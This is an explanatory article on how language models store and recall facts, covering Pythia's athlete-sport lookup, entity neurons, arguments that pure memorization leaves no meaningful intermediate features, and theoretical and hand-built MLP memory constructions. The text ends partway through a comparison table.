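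The neuron could be looking up players or amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. It does at least some amplifying. Its input direction has a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output direction, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular, so it tends to be more active when the residual stream already contains what it writes. The team then removed the parts of its input weights that lay along that output direction and two others that promote baseball in the answer. The AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron gets much of its information from other directions in the residual stream, although earlier layers might represent baseball there in a different form.

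An experiment meant to settle this was misleading. The team removed from each athlete's vector everything that a combination of the other 1,500 or so vectors could reproduce, hoping to leave only what was unique to that person. The neuron still picked out baseball players with an AUC of about 60%, which at first looked like evidence of lookup. The team later realized that the procedure doesn't remove everything the players share. If each baseball player's vector is a common baseball signal plus a lot of individual noise, combinations of the other vectors may not fully capture the common signal. Some of it then survives, and a neuron that only amplifies it could also pass the test.

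Outside lists of athletes, "baseball" is a poor label for this neuron. In news articles it responds to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. In Wikipedia it also responds to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Even where the label works, the neuron represents the answer, so identifying it doesn't explain how the model gets from George Brett's name to baseball.

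### Multi-token embeddings

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table, the embedding, which has one vector per token. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the early MLP layers do something similar for names and other expressions that span several tokens. Within roughly the first 10% to 20% of its layers, the model forms a multi-token embedding, a vector at the last token of the name from which a linear map can recover the person's sport and other attributes. The layers must also identify the right span of text, which is two tokens long in "the athlete Michael Jordan" and three in "On her coronation, Queen Elizabeth II".

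On this view, the vector has a structure that researchers can study, with one direction for basketball, another for Chicago and so on, but the steps that produce it may have no such structure. The team guesses that there isn't much more interpretable structure to find inside these layers, though they can't rule out that there is.

Early layers seem to do more than build such embeddings, because distant text also affects their output. Google DeepMind's team measured this effect on passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They computed the residual stream at a token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few tokens, and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 would mean that distant text makes no difference. After layer 0 the similarity was typically above 0.9 but often below 0.95. It fell gradually until about layer 10 and then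 leveled off. When they kept only the current token, the similarity was much lower even after layer 0, so the model uses neighboring tokens from the start.

Words and word fragments depended little on distant text, while punctuation and common words such as "and" depended on it much more. The team suspects that the model must join a fragment to its neighbors before it can do much else with it, but doesn't need to do this for a comma. The difference between token types fits the idea of multi-token embeddings for names, but it also shows that early layers do other work at the same time.

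### How far the study reaches

The team studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, and many different combinations of that many neurons would produce the same answers. Pythia probably stores more than 50,000 facts, so the same neurons must also help store other facts. All 1,500 facts were of one kind. The team expects similar lookups for other simple facts about people and things, but not necessarily for recall that takes several steps. The hypotheses came largely from Nanda's intuitions about what the layers might be doing, so many alternatives remain untested.

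The team stopped after six or seven person-months. By then they suspected that the mechanism might be "fundamentally uninterpretable", but said they were nowhere near ruling out a solution. About a year later, Nanda called the results fairly negative. Nanda thought the lesson was to give up on fully reverse-engineering models and pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. While admitting to bias, Nanda still ranked the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but had seen little work that built on it.

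### Later evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have published further neuron-level tests of this kind since then, on Pythia or any other model. The findings about layers have more support. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reused the athlete data and fitted probes at each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. All three models had a range of MLP layers in which the sport quickly became readable.

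Guo and colleagues then retrained only those layers to change which sports the models associated with athletes. Compared with edits to other parts of the model, these edits held up better when the question became multiple choice, and the models relearned the original facts more slowly. Choosing layers by their effect on the output, as earlier editing methods do, often worked no better than retraining the whole model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, traced recall in the underlying text models and also found that early MLP layers matter at the entity's name tokens.

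A more surprising result concerns single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by

score = (average activation)² / (spread of the activation across prompts)

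after rescaling each activation against 399 general prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

Yona and colleagues then intervened on these neurons. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a measure of recall about him from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 neurons. In a second experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the vector of an average entity, and switched on the neuron for the entity whose name they had removed. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for the next token in 63.3% of 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they switched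 on another entity's neuron.

This looks like the scheme with one neuron per person, which seemed too wasteful to be realistic. It is much less clear in other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, neurons that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
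| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

(The activation test in this table allowed up to five neurons per entity, but in Qwen2.5-7B a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75.)

Even the Qwen results need careful interpretation. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 makes it write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, which is a bigger change than removing its contribution. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that recall normally depends on that neuron. In the activation test, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best result, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Many of the entities are single words such as "Paris", for which the model doesn't have to combine a first name with a surname. Of the 48 people on the list, 26 had a neuron that passed the suppression test.

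Some of the neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to his usual neuron, and the name of Paris in several languages and scripts led to the usual Paris neuron. This is more than matching a particular string of tokens, and it differs from hashing, which would give a misspelled name an unrelated code.

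If Pythia had an entity cell in layers 2 to 6 that mattered for all of Michael Jordan's facts, it would probably have raised the correlations in the nine-fact test. The two models may work differently. Either way, an entity cell would explain only how a model recognizes a name. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts stored across many other components. How those components turn "this is Obama" into his wife's name remains unexplained.

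Readable neurons also turn up when recall takes more than one step. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and selected 257 neurons by scoring each neuron's contribution to the answer. They picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, made sense for this question, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and manipulating four of the other five groups also changed its top answer. These neurons represent intermediate results, much as the baseball neuron represents a sport. Arora and colleagues don't give the other 234 neurons such a role, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret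 easily.

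## Does pure memorization leave any meaningful intermediate features?

A Google DeepMind team tried and failed to explain how Pythia's MLP layers turn an athlete's name into a sport. In the fourth *Fact Finding* post, they argue that some tasks give a network nothing meaningful to represent between the input and the answer, and that recalling an athlete's sport is close to being one of them. If they are right, a better tool would have had the same problem.

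### The argument

In a pure memorization task, known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Learning that LeBron James played for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. Two datasets of colored points on a plane illustrate how this differs from a task with a pattern to learn. In one, every point is red or blue at random, so a network has to remember the colors one by one. In the other, the points form nine clusters arranged like a checkerboard, and the color depends on the cluster. A network that learns to recognize the clusters can also color new points.

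The feature "is in cluster 4" is a macrofeature because many points share it, and "is point number 317" is a microfeature because it applies to only one. The names come from an analogy with physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, while a macrostate gives only quantities such as pressure and temperature.

A macrofeature is relevant if it helps to predict the answer. With these terms, the argument has four steps:

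1. A pure memorization task has no relevant macrofeatures. If it had one, known examples would help with new ones.
2. Anything the network computes on the way to the answer is therefore an irrelevant macrofeature or a mixture of microfeatures.
3. Irrelevant macrofeatures don't explain the answer, and a mixture of microfeatures means nothing beyond the list of examples in it.
4. The only complete explanation of the network is therefore the lookup table itself.

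The team counts only features available before the lookup. This excludes "plays basketball", which would otherwise seem to be a counterexample to the first step, since many athletes share the property and it predicts the sport perfectly. The network can't use it to find the answer because it is the answer. The rule also excludes anything that follows from the sport.

Irrelevant macrofeatures do occur in Pythia. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so "first name is George" remains there throughout the lookup layers, but this feature does little to explain how the model finds George Brett's sport.

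The third step is easiest to see in an example. A neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James, 1 on Aaron Judge and 0 on everyone else is exactly equal to

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge

Suppose a network has this neuron, A, and two others, B and C. The network answers "basketball" when A + B − C is positive and "baseball" when the sum is negative.

| Athlete | Sport | A | B | C | A + B − C |
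|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | Basketball | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tim Duncan | Basketball | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aaron Judge | Baseball | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| George Brett | Baseball | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The network classifies all four athletes correctly, although no single neuron separates the two sports. Neuron A responds more to Judge than to Duncan, B responds more to Brett than to James, and C responds equally to Duncan and Brett. Each neuron is a small lookup table, and the network adds the tables together. James gets a 3 and Judge a 1 only because those values make the totals come out right, and many other sets of numbers would work too.

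Anyone can rewrite any neuron this way if the set of inputs is finite. We can also describe a neuron that detects vertical edges in photographs as a weighted list of photographs. But "there is a vertical edge on the left" is much shorter than the list, and it predicts how the neuron will respond to new photographs. According to the argument, neurons in a pure memorization task have no such shorter description.

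### Why a random table has no short description

A counting argument shows that a random lookup table can rarely be compressed much as a whole. Suppose someone labels 1,000 names at random as basketball players or not. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, and writing one down takes 1,000 bits, one for each name. A different code might use fewer bits for some tables, but there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so at most one table in 1,024 can have one. If only a tenth of the names belong to basketball players, the table shrinks to about 469 bits, but this saving comes entirely from the label's low base rate.

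*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same idea to define memorization. A hypothesis H compresses the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the full list. The rule "add s", together with a list of exceptions, is shorter than a list of all English plurals. Memorization is the limiting case in which no such saving occurs. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this case directly by training language models on random strings of bits, which contain nothing to generalize from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so weights can evidently hold a table that has no short description.

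This doesn't quite establish the fourth step of the argument. A telephone directory fills hundreds of pages, but two sentences can explain how to look up a number. Similarly, an explanation of an MLP layer could consist of a short account of how it finds entries and a long list of the entries, and the counting argument applies only to the list.

### How close real facts come to pure memorization

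Google DeepMind's team accepts that learning many facts involves "memorization with rules of thumb". For example, adding "s" usually works for English plurals, but a speaker has to memorize "children". Facts can also be correlated. If blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses, a network can store color and shape more efficiently together than separately. Such tasks have relevant macrofeatures worth looking for, and the argument applies only to the exceptions.

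Some rules of thumb can help predict an athlete's sport too. As the previous section described, a probe that saw only the name tokens gave the right sport about half the time, and a name's cultural origin may also offer a clue. By a rough calculation, the model would still have to memorize most of the table. With three equally likely sports, each athlete's entry takes 1.58 bits. If the name makes one sport 50% likely and the other two 25% each, 1.5 bits remain. If the name instead rules out one sport and leaves the other two equally likely, 1 bit remains. In both cases, guessing from the name would be right half the time.

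Some networks also learn structure that they don't need. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that store individual links between entities. The models arranged the entities so that their positions also reflected relationships between entities that never occurred together in training, even when this arrangement was more complex than a plain list of links. This suggests that researchers can't assume a network uses only as much structure as its task requires. The result may not extend to a table of unrelated answers, though, because such a table lacks the overall shape that links between entities form.

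Canary strings are at the other extreme. They are unique codes that the creators of AI tests put in their documents so that developers can keep those documents out of training data. This filtering doesn't always work, and jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of such tests. In a reply to the *Fact Finding* posts, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan cited canary strings as a case that seems to have no macrofeatures. Chan expected a wide enough SAE to find a latent for Michael Jordan, but couldn't see how one would handle a string with no internal structure. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) sums up earlier findings that a model's memory of an ordinary passage depends on many triggers in the text, with general language ability filling the gaps. That ability doesn't help a model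 guess the next character of a random code.

Researchers can test pure memorization by making up facts that follow no rule of thumb. Google DeepMind's team did this with a toy model that learned arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. They found it no easier to interpret than Pythia, with no internal sparsity or meaningful intermediate states. In the toy example described earlier, the division of labor is at least easy to describe, because neurons cover blocks of names that share an answer. The team told Chan privately that they left the integer experiments out of the fourth post because all the results were negative. These results suggest that irregularities in real names didn't cause the team's difficulty in interpreting Pythia, but without a published account nobody can judge how thorough the search was.

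### Entities and relations as meaningful steps

A unified Michael Jordan feature is another possible exception. Beckmann calls the step from the two names to this feature "feature combination" and the step from the feature to the stored facts "feature recall". This intermediate feature has an obvious meaning, although Google DeepMind's team would call it a microfeature.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an example. In a list of 1,500 athletes, Michael Jordan is one example, and recognizing him doesn't help with the others. But a language model's training examples are passages of text, and recognizing him helps predict the text of every passage that mentions him. So Chan, unlike the team, called "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature. Counting passages as the examples seems more useful for a model that stores many facts about each person, because one recognition step helps explain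 all those facts.

The best evidence that models identify an entity before retrieving facts about it is the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. These cells stayed nearly the same after further training turned the model into a chat assistant. In Pythia, the nine-fact test showed no sign of neurons that are used for all the facts about Michael Jordan, although a direction spread over many neurons could still represent him. Even if a model had a clear entity feature, the step from "this is Michael Jordan" to "basketball" would still be one row of a lookup table.

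Beckmann concedes that combination and recall may be two ways of reading the same matrix multiplication. To separate them, Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature, which is the largest weight leading into it divided by the sum of all the weights leading into it, ignoring signs. A ratio near 1 means that a single input dominates, which would indicate recall. But the ratio gives the wrong result for facts that many people share. If 500 basketball players each have a feature with the same weight into "plays basketball", the ratio is 1/500, which would indicate combination, even though only one player's feature is active at a time. A ratio based on the inputs that are active together might work better. Any such measure also needs a list of features. Beckmann suggests getting the list from a transcoder, but then the measure can't independently test whether transcoders find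 the right features.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Anthropic researchers Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) had already seen features for single examples in toy models. They trained small networks to compress 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the training set was small, the network gave each example its own direction. Plotted, the training examples were evenly spaced around a circle, while the features formed a shapeless scatter. With thousands of examples, the network represented five of the underlying features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

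A network can also represent a memorized example and general features at the same time. In a follow-up experiment, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network represented it alongside four general features. These results show that a network can seem to lack meaningful features only because a researcher is looking for the wrong kind. However, the networks only had to reproduce their input, and those trained on sets of intermediate size remained hard to interpret. Henighan and colleagues themselves call the resulting theory of memorization naive.

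Relations can also be meaningful intermediate features. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched two Llama-2 models for neurons that respond to a relation, such as a company's CEO, regardless of which company the prompt mentions. For each of 12 relations, they selected the 3,000 neurons that best distinguished its prompts from other prompts. They then set those neurons to zero and asked about 50 entities not used in the selection. Accuracy fell for most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons were selected with English prompts but also affected answers in other languages, so they respond to more than particular English words.

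The effect of switching off neurons varied widely by type of fact. Switching off only 50 neurons reduced accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, while the model still correctly answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations with 50,000 neurons off. Facts that appear often in a large collection of web text tended to survive better.

Relation neurons are macrofeatures, and many facts depend on them. But the prompt already states the relation, so these neurons provide no information about which person runs which company. In Pythia, the sport lookup works even without the question. So the argument about the step from a name to an attribute still holds.

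### Memorized answers that reuse other computations

The second and third steps of the argument assume that a network does not use irrelevant macrofeatures when it memorizes. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found networks that do use them. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. No rule predicts the wrong answers, so the model has to memorize them.

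The model first learned to add, and for a while it gave the correct sum even for training examples labeled with a wrong one. Later it memorized the wrong answers but still computed the correct ones in its intermediate layers. When Du and colleagues read the model's provisional answer after the third layer, the first digit matched the correct sum in about half of these examples and the memorized answer in about 10%. After the last layer, it matched the correct sum in about 0% and the memorized answer in about 100%.

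Du and colleagues also found how individual neurons contribute to memorization. The model had memorized that 3536 + 4028 is 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). The neuron that mattered most for this error had originally been active on sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept this pattern after memorization, but its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. They call this an outlier heuristic, meaning that the old pattern remains with an exception for one input. When they restored the neurons' earlier activations, the model lost much of its memory of the wrong answers but still added correctly.

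Another of their models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and again had to memorize some wrong answers. Removing the mentor's identity from its internal states substantially impaired its memory of the wrong answers, even though it could have stored each one without working out who Adam's mentor is.

Du and colleagues conclude that the models don't use a lookup mechanism, meaning one that fails when any part of its key is missing. The models still store a separate wrong answer for each input, so they hold a lookup table in the broader sense used here. The experiments show that a neuron can have a readable meaning and still help to store arbitrary entries. This doesn't make the entries more meaningful, since 3536 + 4028 is an exception only because the training data contained that error. Both models were small, and each had a general rule to build on. It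 is unclear what rule a model could start from when it memorizes athletes' sports.

A model might memorize some entries through coincidences. A reader of the *Fact Finding* posts suggested that a model could use the abbreviation VAT (value added tax) to recall that "VA==" stands for "T" in base64, a way of encoding data as text. Each such trick would have a meaningful intermediate step, but it would work for only one entry.

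### Organization without meaningful activations

Even if no individual neuron means anything, there may be a simple explanation of how the neurons together make the network accurate. Google DeepMind's team compares the weak-classifier hypothesis mentioned earlier to bagging, which combines the votes of many separately trained classifiers. If 1,001 neurons each vote on whether an athlete plays basketball, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, provided their errors are independent.

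The team sees two difficulties with hypotheses of this kind. There are endless variations, so whenever an experiment refutes one, a slightly different version remains possible. It is also unclear how anyone would use a confirmed hypothesis, because without meaningful intermediate states there would be little to monitor or change.

A more systematic approach is to let an algorithm search the weights for structure. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting a network's weights into components and defines the network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behavior per data point. Measuring length per data point suits lookup tables better than measuring the whole description, because a table with 1,000 rows may have no short description, but a single lookup uses only one row. If the network stores the rows in separable sets of weights, each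 lookup could have a short description even though the full table is long.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same random labels, changing only the starting weights. The networks gave the same labels to the training images but confidently gave different labels to new ones. This suggests that different networks store the same table in different ways, as we would expect from the argument if many sets of weights work equally well.

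However, the networks didn't seem to learn each entry independently. The number of times a network had to see each image before it got 95% of the labels right fell as the number of images n grew, roughly following

t = a + b/n

With random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. A network needed about 59 presentations of each image when there were 3,125 images, but only about 36 when there were 50,000. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, a × n + b. This looks like a fixed number of presentations for each image, plus about 75,000 that don't depend on the number of images. The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and images made of random pixels. It could reflect shared machinery for storing labels, or just the time any network needs to get training under way.

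Transformers show clearer signs of shared machinery. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models trained to memorize random binary sequences then need fewer repetitions to memorize new ones. Earlier sequences don't help predict a new one, so this is still pure memorization, but the model has learned something general about how to store sequences. It could be a hashing stage, which can give any new input a distinct code.

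The stored entries seem to take up much of a network's weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares the rank of inner layers in networks trained on true and random labels. Rank is roughly the number of independent directions a layer's weights use. It was low with true labels and much higher with random ones, so a few directions would capture less of what the memorizing layers do.

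## How many facts can an MLP store, and can anyone write the weights by hand?

A table of unrelated facts has no short description, so a network that memorizes one needs enough weights to hold every entry. Theorists have worked out how an MLP layer can store close to the largest possible number of facts for its size, and some have used the theory to write weights without training. Writing weights by hand is a demanding test of understanding, because anyone who knows how a network stores facts should be able to set its weights directly. The hand-written networks store facts, but most need several times as many weights as trained ones.

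### A matrix as a memory

An associative memory stores pairs of items and returns the second when it receives the first. A single matrix can do this. Give each name a vector e and each answer a vector u, all of length 1, and add up one term per fact:

W = u(Chicago) e(Michael Jordan)ᵀ + u(San Antonio) e(Tim Duncan)ᵀ + …

Each term responds to an input by producing its own answer, scaled by how much the input overlaps with its own name. For an input x, the output is therefore

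W x = (e(Michael Jordan)·x) u(Chicago) + (e(Tim Duncan)·x) u(San Antonio) + …

The network scores every possible answer by its dot product with this output and picks the highest. Suppose the two names overlap by 0.6 and the two answers are at right angles. "Michael Jordan" then gives Chicago a score of 1 and San Antonio a score of 0.6. The network still picks the right answer, but some of Tim Duncan's entry leaks into the output, which is called cross-talk.

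Name vectors at right angles to each other would produce no cross-talk, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random vectors, the matrix can store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if each name has a different answer. The matrix has d² entries, so the number of facts it can store grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

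The logarithmic factors arise because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong answer. By the variance formula in the proof, a matrix that fits Pythia 2.8B's residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and stores 100,000 names would give the right answer an average lead of 1 over any given wrong answer, with noise of about 0.18. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, a given wrong answer scores higher than the right one about 8 times in a billion. But 100,000 names with 99,999 wrong answers each require about 10 billion comparisons, so the wrong answer would score higher in about 80 of them.

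The condition that answers differ matters because, when many names share an answer, their cross-talk adds up on that answer instead of spreading over thousands of others, and the capacity can fall to about d. With 1,500 athletes and only three sports, the noise would already be about 0.6.

### From a matrix to an MLP layer

An MLP layer can reduce the cross-talk. Suppose that it has m neurons, with input directions wᵢ, output directions vᵢ and the nonlinear function f. Nichani and colleagues prove that weights storing all N facts exist, with high probability over the random vectors, as long as

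m × d ≳ N × polylog(N)

Here polylog(N) stands for some fixed power of log N. The layer has 2md weights, so its capacity too grows almost in proportion to its size. Their proof sketch shows how to choose the weights:

1. Draw the input direction wᵢ of every neuron at random and never change it.
2. Choose a power k and the matching Hermite polynomial hₖ, a member of a standard family. For k = 2 it is t² − 1, up to a scaling factor.
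3. Make the output direction of each neuron a weighted sum of all the stored answers. The weight of each answer is hₖ applied to the neuron's reading of the corresponding name:

vᵢ = (1/m) × [hₖ(wᵢ·e(Michael Jordan)) u(Chicago) + hₖ(wᵢ·e(Tim Duncan)) u(San Antonio) + …]

A single neuron's contribution looks like noise. Averaged over many random directions w, however, the product hₖ(w·a) f(w·b) is proportional to (a·b)ᵏ. Apart from a constant, the output is then approximately

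(e(Michael Jordan)·x)ᵏ u(Chicago) + (e(Tim Duncan)·x)ᵏ u(San Antonio) + …

This is the matrix memory again, with every overlap raised to the power k. The matching name still contributes 1, while an overlap of 0.6 falls to 0.36 for k = 2 and 0.13 for k = 4. The typical overlap of 0.02 between random vectors in Pythia's residual stream falls to 0.0004 even for k = 2. Once k is large enough, the overlaps hardly matter, and the capacity depends on how accurately a limited number of neurons can approximate the average. (The full proof uses a variant in which the output directions are random too, and small changes to the input directions store the facts.)

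This construction spreads each fact over all m neurons, and every output direction mixes all N answers, so no single neuron represents Michael Jordan. The names that activate any one neuron are a random selection.

The theorem assumes that each name already has its own random vector, which the hashing stage of hash and lookup would provide. A second theorem does not need this assumption. Its input is the sum of a subject's vector and a relation's vector, such as "France" plus "capital", much as Pythia's early layers receive the sum of a first name and a surname. The number of MLP weights again has to grow only slightly faster than the number of facts.

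Attention weights can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. When they trained small transformers on 1,024 random facts, the models could make up for a smaller MLP layer with more attention weights, and vice versa. The theory therefore shows that MLP layers can hold facts, but it doesn't explain why language models seem to rely on those layers to do so.

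### The limit set by information

If each of N names has one of M equally likely answers, any storage method needs at least N × log₂ M bits in the weights for perfect recall. For 1,000 names and 32 answers, that is 5,000 bits, or about 1,400 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Trained networks appear to follow the predicted growth. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer networks of many sizes on 32 possible answers and found that the largest number of facts a network could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to m × d.

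A network too small to store the whole table has the lowest loss when it stores the most common entries. If fact frequency follows a power law with exponent 2, the tenth most common fact appears a hundredth as often as the first, and doubling the number of bits the network can store roughly halves the lowest achievable loss.

A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. At the limit of 3.6 bits per weight, they could hold about 18,000 bits, enough to store the sports of more than 11,000 athletes at 1.58 bits each. A neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan would use all of this capacity for facts about one man.

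Theorists still choose dedicated neurons when they want a memory that is easy to analyze. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) study how a model learns to use facts that it has already stored. Their MLP layer has three dedicated neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. For the pair Marie Curie and Poland, one neuron recovers the answer from the subject and the relation, one recovers the relation and one recovers the subject. This memory is easy to interpret, but it needs 3 million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a trained MLP layer, the attention layer learned a similar pattern. How the rest of a model uses a memory may therefore reveal little about how the memory works inside.

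### Short codes and a decoder

The theorem for MLP layers describes how capacity grows, but it is a poor guide to how many parameters a layer needs. By one later calculation, it guarantees storage of N facts only with about N × (log N)¹² parameters, whereas the information limit is about N × log N. For 100,000 facts, the extra factor of (log N)¹¹ is more than 400 billion, using natural logarithms. In practice, the construction needs far fewer parameters than the theorem requires, but still many more than a trained network.

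The calculation comes from Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, who propose a more economical design. It uses a gated MLP layer, a type common in current models, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

neuron output = f(g·x) × (a·x)

The first factor is the gate. It determines whether, and how strongly, the neuron passes on the second.

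A simplified example in the paper shows exactly how the weights store the facts. Adapted to the four names from earlier, it gives each token one slot in the input vector. The first name puts 1 in its slot and the surname puts −1 in its own. If the slots are ordered Michael, Tim, Jordan, Duncan, then "Michael Jordan" is (1, 0, −1, 0). The gate of Michael's neuron reads only the Michael slot. The neuron's second reading has a weight of −1 on Jordan and 0 on Duncan. Tim's neuron has the weights swapped.

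| Name | Michael's neuron | Tim's neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The network recognizes the two real players and rejects the swapped names, which no single linear readout can do. Apart from the minus signs, the weights of Michael's neuron are the row of the table for people named Michael, so a researcher could read the stored facts directly from the weights.

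The general construction loses this readability. It has two parts, an encoder that turns each name into a short code for its answer, and a decoder, a single matrix that expands the code into a full output vector. The steps are as follows:

1. For each answer, find the output vector that best separates it from its rivals. This need not be the answer's own vector. If one answer's vector is twice as long as another's and points the same way, an output in that direction always favors the longer one, so the best output for the shorter one points the opposite way.
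2. Compress these output vectors with a random matrix. This gives each answer a code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Random compression of this kind usually preserves which answer scores highest.
3. Give the encoder's neurons random gates. Then solve a system of linear equations for the remaining input weights, so that the encoder produces exactly the right code for every name.

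The third step works for almost any set of name vectors if there are at least as many adjustable weights as equations. For 100,000 names in 2,560 dimensions, each number in the code needs about 40 neurons, since 40 × 2,560 is 102,400. The short code saves weights because an encoder that produced all 2,560 numbers of the output directly would need thousands of weights per fact.

Because the equations cover all the names together, the table's rows aren't stored in separate weights, and changing the answer for one athlete generally changes weights throughout the encoder.

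In experiments with random vectors, the construction by Dugan and colleagues needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. Ordinary trained MLP layers needed about 20 times fewer than Dugan and colleagues' construction. When Dugan and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder but trained both, that gap narrowed to about 4 times. The gap therefore comes more from the hand-written weights than from the encoder-decoder design.

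### Stored facts that a transformer can't use

An MLP layer in a transformer receives its input from attention, so Dugan and colleagues tested whether a finished MLP layer would still work there. They placed one in a one-layer transformer and trained the other parts to find a name among meaningless tokens and return the answer for that name. To check that the transformer wasn't storing the facts in its attention weights, they replaced the MLP layer with one that held different facts and tested whether the answers changed to match.

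The transformers could use both hand-written and trained MLP layers, but only after several simplifications, including removing the residual connections and holding some of the attention matrices fixed. Dugan and colleagues could fit more facts into a layer of the same size by stretching and shifting the answer vectors to spread them out more evenly, but the transformer then retrieved a smaller share of those facts. The less usable layers tended to be those whose output was most sensitive to small changes in the input.

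Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trace the problem to the decoding margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival:

margin = signal + cross-talk

The signal comes from the stored fact, and the cross-talk, which is usually harmful, comes from all the other facts. A layer stores a fact if the margin is positive against every rival. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), a summary from the same Stanford group, explains that attention passes on a noisy version of the name's vector. A little noise is enough to change the answer if the margin is tiny. In the group's experiments, trained MLP layers stored all the facts as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer's accuracy caught up only once that margin was clearly positive.

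Their own construction is a simpler relative of the random-neuron recipe. Each neuron multiplies two random readings of the input, and its output direction is the sum of all the answers, weighted by the neuron's activation on each name. The effect is to square the overlaps, as with k = 2. ("Hebbian" refers to a memory that adds up pairs in this way.) For random name and answer vectors, the paper proves that the smallest margin is at least

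1 − C × √(N log N / (m d))

for some constant C. Solving for a positive margin gives m × d proportional to N log N, which matches the growth of the information limit. The formula also shows what robustness costs. Raising the guaranteed margin from just above 0 to one half means halving the cross-talk term, which takes four times as many neurons.

The largest savings come from a refined version that chooses each weight matrix by least squares, a standard way of fitting linear equations, instead of at random. The table compares how many parameters each construction needs for the same number of facts:

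| Construction | Compared with Nichani and colleagues | Compared with trained MLP layers |
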